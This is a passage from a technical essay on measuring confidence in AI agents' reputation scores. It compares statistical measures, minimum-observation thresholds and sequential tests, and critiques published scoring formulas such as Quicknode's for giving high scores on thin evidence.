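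A program can also convert certainty back into counts, which lets it discount and combine reports. In Wang and Singh's example, Alice has had eight good and two bad dealings with a supplier, and Bob has had one good and four bad. Jon trusts Alice at 0.2 and Bob at 0.9. After discounting, Alice's ten dealings count as about half an observation and Bob's five as nearly four, so Jon ends up close to Bob's opinion. No exact formula is known for this conversion, so the program has to search for the answer numerically, whereas subjective logic needs only a division.

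### When the evidence conflicts

Wang and Singh set two requirements for any measure of certainty. Certainty should rise with the amount of evidence if the ratio of good to bad outcomes stays the same. It should fall as the evidence becomes more conflicting, meaning closer to an even split of good and bad, if the total number of outcomes stays the same.

All the measures meet the first requirement except the lower bound used alone. Subjective logic fails the second because its uncertainty depends only on n, so four good outcomes and a two–two split both give an uncertainty of 1/3. Labels such as low, medium and high also fail it if a system assigns them by count alone. Wang and Singh proved that their certainty measure meets both requirements. The width of the Wilson interval also meets both, since it narrows as n grows and is widest at an even split.

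The table gives the results for both those records and for agent A before and after it failed a sixth job. The first column of results is 1 minus the uncertainty, so a higher number means more confidence in every column except the interval width.

| Good, bad | Subjective logic (1 − uncertainty) | Width of Wilson interval | TRAVOS, margin 0.1 | Wang and Singh's certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 0 | 0.67 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
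| 2, 2 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.37 | 0.29 |
| 5, 0 (agent A) | 0.71 | 0.43 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| 5, 1 (A after a failure) | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.46 |

The TRAVOS measure passes here, but it can violate the second requirement if the margin is very wide. With a margin of 0.45, one good and one bad outcome give a confidence of 0.99, while two good outcomes give 0.97. A margin that wide would be of little use, so this is a minor defect.

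When A's sixth job fails, confidence rises under subjective logic and falls under the other three measures. Both results make sense because the measures capture different things. Subjective logic bases confidence on how much of the score still comes from the prior, and a sixth job reduces that share whatever its outcome. The other measures describe how precisely the record pins down the true success rate. Five straight successes suggest a rate near the top of the scale, and one failure makes a much wider range plausible.

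Jøsang has since defended the separation in *Uncertainty Characteristics of Subjective Opinions* (Jøsang, Cho and Chen, 2018). The paper uses "vacuity" for a lack of evidence, which the uncertainty number measures, and "dissonance" for evidence that supports contradictory conclusions, which it treats as a separate quantity. It credits Wang and Singh with raising the issue for the simple case of good and bad outcomes. Separating the two is also useful in practice because they call for different remedies. An operator can fix a lack of evidence by giving the agent more jobs, but conflicting evidence may persist however many jobs the agent gets, and it can be a sign that one score covers two kinds of work.

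*Confidence as a Means to Assess the Accuracy of Trust Values* (Kiefhaber, Anders and colleagues, 2012) gives an example of this from electricity networks. A solar plant may forecast its own output very accurately at night and poorly at noon, so describing both takes separate trust scores. The paper's confidence value has components for the number, age and variance of the observations. The number component rises along an S-shaped curve and reaches 1 at a threshold that the designer sets. One of the systems the paper describes needed about 25 observations on average for an accurate trust value. With the threshold at 25, A's five jobs would get a number component of 0.03, and B's 200 would get 1.

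The variance component is 0 when outcomes vary as much as possible, as they do for an agent that fails exactly half its jobs. It would still be 0 after 10,000 jobs, when the agent's success rate was known to within a percentage point. This component shows how well the score predicts any single job, whereas the measures of Wang and Singh and of TRAVOS show how well the record determines the score. A relying party that confused the two could order hundreds of extra tests on an agent whose record was already clear.

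There is little evidence that any of these measures improves predictions. Wang and Singh predicted each rating of five Amazon sellers of the *Slumdog Millionaire* soundtrack from the seller's earlier ratings. Their errors were 10% to 20% smaller than those of the plain average, while Jøsang's method did worse than the average for all five sellers. This result is hard to reconcile with the method as they describe it. They used belief alone as the prediction, without the part of the uncertainty that subjective logic adds back to make a score. For a well-rated seller, belief is lower under their formula than under the version of Jøsang's that they tested (0.84 against 0.96 after 25 perfect ratings), so their formula should have predicted worse. The sellers were also nearly all good, so the test is weak evidence of how well the methods tell good agents from bad ones.

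### Related observations

Every formula so far uses n and assumes the observations are independent, but observations of agents often aren't. Suppose an agent makes 100 tool calls in ten sessions of ten calls each. If it misunderstands the client at the start of a session, most of the calls in that session will fail together, and the tenth failure adds little information beyond the first.

The correlation within sessions, ρ, measures how strongly the outcomes of calls in the same session are related. It is 0 if the outcome of one call doesn't help predict the others and 1 if all the calls in a session succeed or fail together. The effective number of observations is the number of independent observations that would provide the same information. It is calculated from the variance, a measure of how much a result varies by chance.

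Let one call have variance v. If ten calls are independent, the variance of their total is 10v. If they are related, each call also varies together with the nine others, which adds 10 × 9 × ρv. The total variance is then 10v(1 + 9ρ), so it is 1 + 9ρ times as large as it would be for independent calls. With ρ = 0.5 this factor is 5.5. An average over 100 related calls is therefore as unreliable as an average over 100/5.5, or about 18, independent ones. In general, with m calls in each session,

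effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

A system applies the correction by dividing both tallies by the factor before computing anything else. If 95 of the 100 calls succeeded, the tallies become 17.3 good and 0.9 bad. The Wilson lower bound falls from 0.888 to 0.751, and subjective logic's uncertainty rises from 0.02 to 0.10. The beta score falls from 0.941 to 0.905 because the prior has more weight when the record is smaller.

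Longer sessions add little information. With ρ at 0.5, ten sessions are equivalent to at most 10/0.5, or 20, independent observations. If each session had 1,000 calls instead of 10, the record would contain 10,000 calls, but the effective number would rise only from 18 to just under 20. A system that counts raw calls would still report almost no uncertainty for this agent. Only observing more sessions would reduce the uncertainty much further.

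An operator can estimate ρ from how much the sessions differ. If 90% of calls succeed and the calls are independent, the success rates of ten-call sessions should have a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points. With ρ at 0.5, it would be about 22 points. But ten sessions are too few to estimate ρ well. A simple and cautious alternative is to count each session as a single observation, which assumes that ρ is 1 and gives 10 effective observations instead of 18.

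Sessions can also be related. If an airline's booking system fails for a day, all of that day's clients may report a bad job, and a flaw in a model's latest version affects every session that runs on it. Grouping by session doesn't correct for these links, so an operator who knows about them should group by day or model version instead. Forgetting factors, which give old evidence less weight, also reduce and cap the effective number of observations.

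### Errors that more observations don't reduce

A confidence value measures sampling error, which is the chance that the success rate over a limited number of jobs differs by luck from the agent's true success rate. More jobs reduce this error and so raise the confidence value, even though they don't reduce errors that affect all the jobs in the same way.

Errors in judging outcomes are the clearest case. If an agent fails 5% of its jobs, the monitor that catches only 60% of failures, with no false alarms, records a failure rate of 3% and a success rate of 97%. After 200 jobs, the Wilson interval runs from 0.936 to 0.986, which happens to include the true success rate of 0.95. After 20,000 jobs, it runs from 0.968 to 0.972, and the true rate is far outside it. The additional data makes the relying party more confident in an incorrect success rate.

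Faked records can raise certainty in the same way. If agent A's owner added 195 invented successes to its five real ones, A would have 200 good outcomes in 200. Its certainty by Wang and Singh's formula would be 0.97, higher than B's 0.93, because A's record would have none of the failures found in an honest record of that length. Teacy and colleagues ran simulations in which a client with no experience of its own relied on 20 other agents, all of which lied. Even with the TRAVOS method for discounting unreliable sources, the client's estimates were worse than if it had assumed a success rate of 0.5 for every agent.

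The jobs in the record must also resemble the work that the relying party has in mind. Teacy and colleagues assume that all the jobs in a record come with similar obligations, and they advise assessing an agent separately for each kind of obligation. Adding up different clients' tallies also assumes that the agent treats all clients alike, that the clients report truthfully, and that they agree on what counts as a success. The paper notes that an agent may put more effort into the clients it values most. The four measures would be the same even if all of B's 200 jobs had been domestic rail tickets for one large customer.

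Finally, all four formulas assume that the agent's success rate stays the same. Wang and Singh justify this for a supplier such as an airline, whose quality changes slowly because it depends on aircraft, lounges and training. But an operator can replace the model behind an agent in an afternoon, and the confidence value then stays the same even though the record describes the old agent.

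## How many observations are enough

Under every formula above, agent A's score from five jobs has lower confidence than agent B's from 200. A marketplace still has to decide whether to show clients A's score at all. Most systems require a minimum number of observations, and the published minimums differ widely.

Bouts, a site where agents compete in public challenges such as debugging, withholds an agent's statistics until the agent has completed 3 submissions (*Verified Reputation*). Quicknode, which runs a public explorer for the ERC-8004 registries, labels confidence low below 5 interactions, medium from 5 to 49 and high from 50 in its *Reputation formula (v1.3)*. Sato's low-confidence flag is removed at 20 sessions. *SwarmScore V1* (Stone, 2026), an Internet-Draft that expired in September, requires 50 browser sessions and 25 payment transactions within 90 days for any trust tier, and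 100 sessions and 50 transactions for the top tier.

*Reputation Core*, a software library for scoring agents, computes confidence as n / (n + 15), where n is the number of interactions. This equals 1 minus the uncertainty in subjective logic, but with 15 imaginary outcomes instead of 2. A score is provisional when confidence is below 0.2 (up to 3 interactions), and confidence is high at 0.7 or above (at least 35 interactions). AWS's *Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy* describes a design that scores each agent on its latest 50 actions.

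Few of these numbers come with a reason. Bouts points out that an agent with 100 on its only submission would look better than one averaging 85 over 50 submissions, although a single run is not evidence of reliability. This is a good argument for having a minimum, but it supports 10 or 30 as well as it supports 3. Quicknode gives no reason for 5 or 50, and Sato does not derive the 20. Stone says only that 100 sessions and 50 transactions are "meaningful volume". Kiefhaber and colleagues come closest to an empirical reason, since one of their systems needed about 25 observations on average to reach an accurate value.

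### What a clean record rules out

Each of these counts can be translated into something a relying party can use. Suppose an agent fails a share f of its jobs and the jobs are independent. The chance that it completes n jobs without a failure is (1 − f)ⁿ. An agent that fails 45% of the time would complete five in a row only 5% of the time, so five clean jobs are fairly strong evidence against a failure rate above 45%. The highest failure rate that survives this test is the 95% upper bound, which solves (1 − f)ⁿ = 0.05:

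upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The exact lower bound of 0.478 on agent A's success rate was stricter than this, because it allowed a 2.5% chance of error instead of 5%. The table applies the formula to the published counts, assuming no failures.

| Clean observations | What changes at this count | Highest failure rate not ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Bouts publishes the agent's statistics | 63% |
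| 4 | *Reputation Core* stops calling the score provisional | 53% |
| 5 | Quicknode raises confidence to medium | 45% |
| 20 | Sato's flag comes off | 14% |
| 35 | *Reputation Core* calls confidence high | 8.2% |
| 50 | Quicknode calls confidence high | 5.8% |
| 100 | An agent has enough browser sessions for Stone's top tier | 3.0% |

An agent with 50 ratings, all positive, and a "high" label could still be failing one job in 17. That failure rate might be acceptable for restaurant bookings. Three observations, the figure at the top of the table, rule out very little, since an agent that fails half its submissions will pass three in a row one time in eight.

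A relying party can also choose the failure rate it wants to rule out and calculate how many observations it needs. Ruling out 5% takes 59 observations with no failures, ruling out 1% takes 299, and ruling out 0.1% takes 2,995. Beyond the first few dozen observations, dividing 3 by the failure rate gives nearly the same answer. An agent that has failed needs a longer record. To rule out 5%, it needs 93 observations if one was a failure and 124 if two were.

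### Which observations the count includes

A minimum count protects a relying party only if the score is computed from the observations being counted. Quicknode counts every rating that a client hasn't withdrawn, plus completed checks by independent validators. But the ratings average, the largest part of the score, includes only ratings from 0 to 100 whose tag is on an approved list, such as "quality" or "uptime". An agent with 49 ratings under other tags and one rating for quality therefore gets high confidence for an average based on one client's rating.

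*Reputation Core* has a similar gap, because it bases confidence on interactions and performance on reviews. One test in its code checks that an agent with 15 interactions and no reviews gets a confidence of 0.5.

Sato avoids this by keeping a separate count for each of the five dimensions and flagging the composite score if any count is below 20. But the flag can then be slow to clear, because the adaptability score gets evidence only when the policy system refuses something the agent tried to do. An agent that is refused in one session out of ten needs about 200 sessions to reach 20 observations, and an agent that never asks for anything forbidden would stay flagged permanently.

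Bouts applies its minimum to an agent's total completions but publishes averages by category. An agent with one completion in each of three categories therefore gets three averages, each based on one result. Bouts prints the number of results beside each average, so a careful reader can see this.

Related observations should also count for less toward any minimum. Travel agent C makes about 25 tool calls per session, so the 50 actions in AWS's window would cover only two of its sessions.

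### Estimating a rate within a margin

Ruling out a bad agent is easier than measuring how good an agent is. For measuring, Mui, Mohtashemi and Halberstadt (2002), in *A Computational Model of Trust and Reputation*, proposed a sample-size rule that later trust models took up. The relying party chooses a margin of error ε and an acceptable chance δ of missing by more than that margin. A standard result in probability, the Chernoff bound, limits the chance that the observed success rate misses the true one by ε or more after m independent jobs to 2e^(−2mε²). Setting this equal to δ and solving for m gives

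m = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

For a margin of 0.1 and a δ of 0.05, the required number of jobs is 3.69 / 0.02, or 185. Halving the margin to 0.05 quadruples the number to 738, and a margin of 0.01 requires 18,445.

The rule is conservative because it has to hold for any true success rate. The usual normal approximation requires only about 96 jobs for a margin of 0.1, even in the hardest case, where the agent succeeds half the time. A margin of 0.1 is wide for the agents most clients choose between. A score of 0.97 ± 0.1 is consistent with both an agent that never fails and one that fails 13% of its jobs.

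Mui and colleagues gave evidence from fewer than m observations a weight of n/m, where n is the number of observations. With m at 185, agent A's five jobs would get a weight of 0.027 and agent B's 200 would get full weight. When a report passes through a chain of agents, the weights multiply, so one link with few observations lowers the weight of the whole chain. Mui and colleagues also acknowledged in a footnote that assuming independence is unrealistic for two agents that deal with each other repeatedly, so 185 is too low for such pairs.

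The number of people or agents giving ratings also matters. *Robustness of Reputation Based Trust* examines how many other agents a client should query about a provider when a known share of them lie by reporting the reverse. If the client takes the majority answer and 20% of the raters lie independently, seven raters are enough to be right 95% of the time. If 40% lie, it takes about 65. If the liars work together, their answers are no longer independent, and no number of raters guarantees that accuracy.

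### Harms of different sizes

The number of observations needed depends on how much a failure costs. Suppose a client will accept an average loss of $1 per job from failures. If a failure means a $20 rebooking fee, the client can accept a 5% failure rate, and 59 jobs without a failure are enough. If a failure sends $50,000 to the wrong account, the client can accept only a 0.002% failure rate, and ruling out anything higher takes about 150,000 jobs without a failure. An agent doing 200 jobs a month would need more than 60 years to complete that many, and its operator would have replaced the model many times by then.

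Only jobs in which the agent could have committed the failure count as observations of it. If a travel-booking agent handles a passport scan in one job out of ten, 1,000 clean jobs include 100 chances to leak one. The upper bound on the leak rate is then 3% for jobs that involve a passport, although a relying party who counts all 1,000 jobs might assume 0.3%.

Counting live jobs therefore can't establish that serious failures are rare enough. Operators can get more evidence by creating the dangerous situations themselves. In AWS's design, every change to an agent's prompt, configuration or tools triggers tests that include attempts to trick it into leaking data, and a single unauthorised tool call blocks the release. The system also mixes a small share of invented cases with known right answers into live traffic. Invented cases can give an agent thousands of chances to fail in an afternoon,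 but the resulting failure rate carries over to real work only if the testers anticipated the situations the agent will meet there.

The other approach is to reduce the cost of a failure. If the client caps payments at $500, the tolerable failure rate rises to 0.2%, and the number of observations needed falls from about 150,000 to 1,497. That is still a long record, but a busy agent could build it in a few months.

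### The jump at the threshold

Quicknode changes an agent's label from medium to high at its 50th clean rating, although that rating lowers the upper bound on its failure rate only from 5.9% to 5.8%. The label stays at medium from the 5th clean rating to the 49th, while the bound falls from 45% to 5.9%. A relying party that acts on the label will therefore treat an agent with 49 clean ratings like one with 5 rather than one with 50. A known threshold also gives an owner whose agent has 47 ratings a strong reason to find three more.

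Scaling the score by volume removes the jump but causes a different problem. Stone multiplies an agent's browser success rate by n/100 and its payment success rate by n/50, each capped at 1, and combines them into a score out of 1,000. An agent with a perfect record of 50 sessions and 25 transactions gets 500. So does an agent with 100 sessions and 50 transactions that fails half of them. A client who sees only the score can't tell the first agent, which is probably excellent, from the second, which is certainly poor. The scaling also makes the published minimum of 50 sessions and 25 transactions misleading. The lowest tier requires a score of 700, so an agent that has just reached the minimum can't qualify even with a perfect record. But at full volume, an agent that fails 15% of the time reaches the top tier.

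Comparing the whole interval with the threshold makes better use of the evidence. *Confidence regions for SAFE AI compliance scores* (2026) proposes three verdicts. A system passes if its whole interval is above the threshold, fails if its whole interval is below it, and is undecided if the interval contains the threshold. If a client wants a success rate above 0.9, agent B passes with an interval of 0.936 to 0.986, agent A is undecided with an interval of 0.566 to 1, and an agent with 100 good jobs out of 200 fails. No separate minimum count is necessary, because having few observations makes the interval wide, and a wide interval usually contains the threshold.

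The interval has to account for correlation between observations. The paper simulates a chain of two agents whose compliance scores have a correlation of 0.71. At some thresholds, the chain passes when the calculation treats the two scores as independent, but the result is undecided when the calculation includes the correlation.

An agent whose score is near a threshold may also cross it repeatedly. AWS requires a score 5 points above the bottom of a tier to enter it, and demotes the agent only when its score falls to the bottom. This gap makes switching between tiers slower and less frequent but does not prevent it, although AWS states that it does. If the score were a plain success rate over 50 actions, each action would be worth 2 points, and the score of an agent that succeeds 90% of the time would vary by about 4 points through luck.

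### Checking after every job

The upper bound's 95% confidence level holds only if somebody fixes the number of jobs beforehand. Suppose a marketplace awards a badge for "under 5% failures" and checks after every job whether the upper bound has dropped below 5%. As above, this happens, for example, at job 59 for an agent with no failures, job 93 with one failure and job 124 with two. An agent whose true failure rate is 5% shouldn't get the badge, but it has a 4.8% chance of getting it at job 59. If it has failed once by then, it gets another chance at job 93. Its total chance of getting the badge reaches 9% by job 124 and nearly 13% by job 208. If it kept working indefinitely, it would be certain to get the badge eventually.

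An owner can inflate an agent's score by publishing it when the record happens to look good, an error called optional stopping. An agent that succeeds at 80% of its jobs has a 33% chance of a perfect record after five jobs. If the owner can publish the score at any time from the fifth job on, the chance that the record is 90% or better at some point is about one half. Requiring at least 20 jobs reduces the problem. The chance of a record of 90% or better is then 21% at job 20 and 24% at some point from then on.

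The statistician Abraham Wald developed the sequential test during the Second World War, while working on the inspection of military supplies. The relying party chooses a failure rate it would be happy with, such as 1%, and one it wants to rule out, such as 5%. It then tracks the ratio of the probability of the agent's record at the first rate to its probability at the second. The ratio starts at 1. Each successful job multiplies it by 0.99/0.95, or about 1.042, and each failure by 0.01/0.05, or 0.2. The relying party accepts the agent when the ratio reaches 20, rejects it when the ratio falls to 1/20, and otherwise keeps observing.

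The owner can safely check the ratio after every job. If a bad agent fails 5% of its jobs, each job multiplies its ratio by 0.95 × 1.042 + 0.05 × 0.2 on average, which is exactly 1 before rounding. A quantity that starts at 1, never goes below zero and stays level on average has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, no matter how often the owner checks it or when they decide to stop.

An agent without failures passes the sequential test after 73 jobs. The test with a fixed number of jobs took 59, so being able to check the results at any time requires 14 more. Each failure adds 39 clean jobs to the number needed, and two failures within the first seven jobs end the test. A fixed test that is equally good at recognising both kinds of agent needs 181 jobs and allows up to four failures. The sequential test is quicker on average, taking roughly 110 jobs for an agent that fails 1% of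 the time and roughly 80 for one that fails 5%. It is slowest for agents that fail around 2.5% of the time, because the ratio then drifts neither up nor down. Like all the calculations in this section, it assumes independent jobs and a stable failure rate.

AWS uses a cruder safeguard, promoting an agent only if its score has stayed above the promotion threshold for the whole window. A brief lucky spike in the score is therefore not enough, but AWS gives no error rate for the rule.

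### What to show below the minimum

The simplest option is to hide the score. Bouts shows "Building Reputation" on profiles instead, and a program that queries the site's data directly gets no statistics either. Hiding the score protects clients from lucky newcomers, but it also conceals early failures, so an agent with two terrible results looks the same as one that has never competed.

Hood's draft lets an issuer enter a null value for a dimension of the score with too little data, so that a program doesn't mistake a missing number for a bad one. Its example does this for an agent's reputation among its peers. *Anduin* (2026), a reputation system for agent marketplaces, calculates ratings separately for each buyer, based on payments by other buyers who have used some of the same providers. A new provider has no rating until at least one of those buyers has used it, and a buyer with no history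 may have to start from a list of approved providers.

The second option is to publish the score with a warning, which works only if relying parties read it. Quicknode tells them to ignore a score with low confidence, but a program that sorts agents by score may not check the label. That would matter because the first rating changes the score so much. A new agent has a score of 0. One perfect rating raises it to 85, or to 100 on networks that do not yet have a validation registry. Even the worst possible rating raises it to 35 or 41, because the parts of the formula for distinct clients and for unwithdrawn ratings are then at their maximum.

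Many systems start agents at a default value instead. EvoMap's *Reputation System*, which covers agents that publish assets for others to use, starts them at 50 out of 100, as KavachOS does. EvoMap also discounts gains and halves penalties for agents with five or fewer publications. This keeps newcomers near 50, as a strong prior would. Anyone who starts again under a new name gets the halved penalties again.

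The table shows what a client would see for an untried agent, an agent with two perfect jobs and an agent with two complete failures. The ratings come from different clients, and the agents have no credentials. The last row uses the optimistic prior from the comparison of priors, which adds 18 imaginary good outcomes and 2 imaginary bad ones.

| Method | Untried | Two perfect jobs | Two failures |
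|---|---|---|---|
| Bouts | hidden | hidden | hidden |
| Quicknode, with validation registry | 0, low confidence | 85, low confidence | 35, low confidence |
| *Reputation Core* | 50, provisional | 56, provisional | 44, provisional |
| Beta formula, uniform prior | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Beta formula, optimistic prior | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.82 |

*Reputation Core* and the beta formula correctly rank the untried agent between the other two agents, while Quicknode's formula ranks it last. Quicknode's stated principle is that agents must earn their reputation, and until version 1.1 its formula gave untried agents 35 or 41 points. Version 1.1 set their scores to 0, but agents with only a bad record still get the same unearned points.

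A default score is of little use to a newcomer if clients never see it. *Internet 3.0* (2025) ranks agents somewhat as a search engine ranks web pages, but distributes a fixed share of the total rank according to a prior that ignores history. The paper proves that this gives every newcomer a rank above zero. The guarantee is weak. If the reserved share were 15% and spread evenly over 10,000 agents, each would be guaranteed 0.0015% of the total, which wouldn't put it near the first page of results.

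The remaining option is to borrow an estimate from similar agents. In *Trust beyond reputation*, a client groups the agents it has dealt with by their features and computes a beta score for each group. It then averages the scores of the groups a newcomer belongs to, weighting each group by its share of the client's past jobs. Suppose a client has had 90 good jobs in 100 with agents from the newcomer's developer, and 30 in 50 with agents that run on the same model. The newcomer's estimate is two-thirds of 0.892 plus one-third of 0.596, or 0.79. On data from the review site Epinions, this method compared favourably with trust models that used more complete histories.

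The group estimate is misleading when the newcomer is unlike its group. For example, a malicious agent from a reputable developer gets a high estimate. The paper's refinement splits each group into mostly honest and mostly dishonest members, then uses other agents' reports about the newcomer to judge which subgroup it resembles. If no other agent has dealt with the newcomer, the method falls back on the plain group estimate.

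Borrowing can also produce false confidence. In one version of the calculation, the newcomer inherits a weighted average of the groups' tallies, which in the example is 70 good jobs and about 13 bad ones. A confidence value computed from those tallies would be close to agent B's, even though the newcomer has done no jobs. The paper's rule for when a client may share a group estimate has the same weakness. It uses the Chernoff bound to set a minimum number of jobs but adds up the jobs of all members, so 185 jobs with one member would be enough to share an estimate for the whole group.

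*Reputation Core* adds points for credentials to a starting score of 50, including 5 for a verified identity, 7 for a security audit and 3 for open-source code, up to a maximum of 80. An untried agent with every credential starts at that maximum. One of the library's tests describes an agent with fewer credentials, 50 interactions and an average rating of 4.2 stars out of 5, and the formula gives it about 77. A client can't tell from the scores alone which agent has done any work, so it also has to check the confidence value that the library returns with each score, which is 0 for the first agent and 0.77 for the second.

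A borrowed estimate deserves more weight when success rates vary less within the group. If those rates have an average m and a variance v, the matching beta prior is equivalent to m(1 − m)/v − 1 imaginary outcomes. For a developer whose agents average 90% with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, that is 35 outcomes. With a standard deviation of 10 points, it is 8, so the developer's record should count for no more than eight of the newcomer's own jobs, even if its other agents have completed a million jobs in total.

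## High scores from little evidence

A marketplace will publish some very high scores based on little data even if every client rates honestly. If 1,000 agents each succeed at 80% of their jobs, about 328 of them will have a perfect record after five jobs, because 0.8⁵ is 0.328. About 107 will still have one after 10 jobs, and about 12 after 20. After 50 jobs, there is a 1.4% chance that any of them will.

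The 328 agents are no better than the other 672, but a ranking by success rate puts them in the first 328 places. Agent B, with 194 good jobs out of 200, would rank 329th. An agent that succeeds 97% of the time has only a 0.2% chance of completing 200 jobs without a failure, so this ranking keeps good agents off the top once they have done enough jobs to have failed at some.

Clients who hire from the top of the list will be disappointed, because the 328 agents will succeed in about 80% of their next jobs. Clients may conclude that the agents became careless once they had a reputation, although the agents have not changed.

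In a real market agents differ, so a perfect record is some evidence of quality. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 agents are excellent and succeed 97% of the time, while the other 900 are mediocre and succeed 80% of the time. After five jobs, about 86 excellent agents and 295 mediocre ones have perfect records, so an agent with a perfect record has a 23% chance of being excellent. After 20 jobs, about 54 excellent agents and 10 mediocre ones still have perfect records, and the chance rises to 84%. The beta formula gives every agent with a 5-for-5 record the same score, 0.857, so it can't separate the two kinds after five jobs.

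As more agents register, more of them will get high scores by luck, and the number of agents is growing quickly. The front page of Quicknode's *ERC-8004 Explorer* listed ten agents that had registered within about half an hour. According to Quicknode's *FAQ*, one account can register any number of agents. If an owner launches 20 copies of an agent that succeeds 80% of the time and gives each copy ten jobs, there is a 90% chance that at least one copy gets all ten right. The owner can then keep that copy and retire the others. This looks like ordinary quality control, and the remaining copy's ratings are all genuine.

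### How one rating earns 85 points

Thin data can also produce a high score because of the formula. Quicknode publishes its formula in full, and the current version, 1.3, is

score = 0.50 × feedback + 0.15 × validation + 0.20 × distinct clients + 0.15 × ratings not withdrawn

Each part runs from 0 to 100. Feedback is the average of the qualifying ratings, and validation is the average mark from independent validators. The third part is the number of different clients as a percentage of the number of ratings, and the fourth is the percentage of ratings that clients have not withdrawn. On networks that have no validation registry yet, Quicknode drops the validation part and scales up the other three weights to 0.5882, 0.2353 and 0.1765.

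This is how a single perfect rating takes a new agent to 85. Feedback is 100, validation is 0 and the last two parts are at their maximum, so the score is 50 + 0 + 20 + 15 = 85. On a network without a validation registry, the score is 100. In both cases, no agent without validations can score higher, however many good ratings it has.

The last two parts are meant to reveal two warning signs, repeated ratings from a few clients and withdrawn ratings. An agent with one rating cannot have repeat ratings, so it gets full points for distinct clients. Further ratings can then only leave its score unchanged or lower it. If the same client hires the agent again and gives another 100, the distinct-clients part falls to 50 and the score to 75. A third perfect rating from that client lowers the score to 72.

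Version 1.3 also created a much larger drop. If an agent has at least 20 qualifying ratings and they are almost identical, Quicknode multiplies their average by 0.25. The rule targets floods of fake ratings, but honest ratings can trigger it too. An agent with 19 perfect ratings from 19 clients scores 85, and a twentieth perfect rating from a new client cuts the score to 48. A rating of 90 from a twenty-first client then adds enough variation to bring the score back to 85. If clients give 100 for every successful job, an agent that succeeds 97% of the time has a 54% chance of triggering the rule.

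Any agent with a single rating still gets the 35 or 41 points that untried agents got before version 1.1. Version 1.2 introduced the list of approved tags, and version 1.3 added another filter against fakes besides the rule about identical ratings, but neither changed this.

Even a rating that doesn't qualify can leave a new agent with a score. Quicknode's *FAQ* lists quality, safety, cost, speed and accuracy as the tags that the explorer recognises, but only quality is on the approved list for the score. A client who gives 100 for accuracy therefore leaves a new agent with a score of 35, the same as a client who gives it 0 for quality. Scores also aren't comparable between networks that use different weights, although Quicknode's *ERC-8004 glossary* (2026) says that a score of 78 means the same on every network. The same single rating can produce 85 or 100 depending on the weights.

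Denscope's *Reputation API* scores the same kind of agent differently. It gives up to 40 points for the share of positive ratings, up to 20 for age (in full after 90 days) and up to 20 for activity (in full at two ratings per active day), then subtracts points for incidents and suspected fake raters. One good rating on the first day earns 40 + 0 + 10 = 50 points out of a possible 80, although the documentation shows an example score of 85. If an active day is one on which the agent gets a rating, an agent that sits idle for 90 days and then gets one good rating scores 70, the same as an agent with 90 good ratings on 90 separate days.

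Three months after the agent registered, RNWY's *EarlyAgent* page showed one review and a trust score of 68 out of 95. The agent's listed address is on example.com, a domain reserved for documentation, so there may be no working service behind it. RNWY prints the number of reviews next to the score and labels the agent "Developing", which gives careful readers a reason to doubt the score.

### When the score loses its label

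The score often appears without the confidence value, so relying parties can't always follow Quicknode's advice to ignore low-confidence scores. If they all could and did, the 85 for a single rating would do no harm. The explorer's front page lists ten featured agents with their names, networks and scores, which run from 91 to 99, but no confidence values or counts. On a network without a validation registry, a single rating of 98 is enough for a score of 99. Quicknode's editors choose the featured agents and may well check the evidence first, but a visitor can't tell from the table whether they did.

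A program can also use a score without its confidence label. Quicknode's *Agents* (2026), which documents its data service, shows the score and the confidence value as separate fields, so a developer can use the score without reading the confidence value. Quicknode's *ERC-8004 API* (2026) advertises a ready-made score from 0 to 100 to developers who don't want to implement the formula, and its description doesn't mention confidence. If a developer sets a threshold of 85 on the score alone, the program will accept the agent with one perfect rating but reject agent B, which scores 84 if each of its 200 clients gave it 100 for a good job or 0 for a bad one.

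A language model may be making the choice, and models can be very sensitive to ratings. Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, had 17 models choose between pairs of similar products in a simulated online shop. For 14 of the models, a higher rating raised a product's chance of being chosen by roughly 30 to 80 percentage points. For 30 human participants, the increase was 5 points and not statistically significant. The experiment didn't vary the number of reviews, so it can't show whether the models would have discounted a high rating based on only a few.

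In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) showed three models pages of eight products with randomly altered prices, ratings and review counts, and estimated how much each feature affected the models' choices. For all three models, a lead of 0.1 stars affected the choice about as much as having three times as many reviews.

Their estimates show roughly how leaving out the rating count would affect a choice between agents A and B. If a good job earns five stars and a bad one earns one star, A averages 5.00 from 5 ratings and B averages 4.88 from 200. The models would choose A about 1.8 to 2.7 times as often as B if shown only the averages, but B about 2.6 to 5.6 times as often as A if also shown the counts. This calculation applies estimates for household goods to agents, and newer models have since replaced all three, but it does suggest that a model can allow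 sensibly for thin data if it has the count.

The safest way to supply the count is to return it with the score. Ethereum's *ERC 8004* does this with a summary function that returns the number of ratings and their average. Denscope also offers an evaluation service that can return "insufficient signal" instead of a high, medium or low trust band, so a program that reads only the band won't mistake missing evidence for a middling record. But Denscope's separate confidence labels don't cover agents with one or two ratings, because low means no ratings and medium means three to nine.

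A client can't tell from the confidence value what kind of work the record covers or how carefully anyone checked it. *AgentReputation* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) describes an agent with 500 debugging jobs and a 92% success rate, and a newer one with 50 debugging jobs and 30 security audits. A client needs an audit of a contract that handles $10 million. A single score would probably favour the first agent, even if it had done only ten security jobs, checked only by automated scanners, while experts had reviewed all 30 of the second agent's audits.

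### Ranking by the lower bound

The lower bound accounts for thin data in a single number, so it needs no separate label that could get lost. Ranking by it became popular on the web after Miller (2009) recommended it to programmers in *How Not To Sort By Average Rating*. In Miller's example, ranking by average puts an item with 2 positive ratings out of 2 above one with 100 out of 101. Their Wilson lower bounds are 0.342 and 0.946, which reverses the order. Miller devised the method for a website of joke facts and reports that Reddit, Yelp and Digg came to use it.

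The table compares four ways of ranking agents. The Quicknode row assumes that the network has a validation registry but no validations, and that each client gives one rating of 100 or 0. The last row uses a prior of 16 good and 4 bad imaginary outcomes, which suits a market where a typical agent succeeds 80% of the time.

| Ranking by | Untried agent | Agent A (5 of 5) | Mediocre veteran (800 of 1,000) | Agent B (194 of 200) |
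|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | none | 1.000 | 0.800 | 0.970 |
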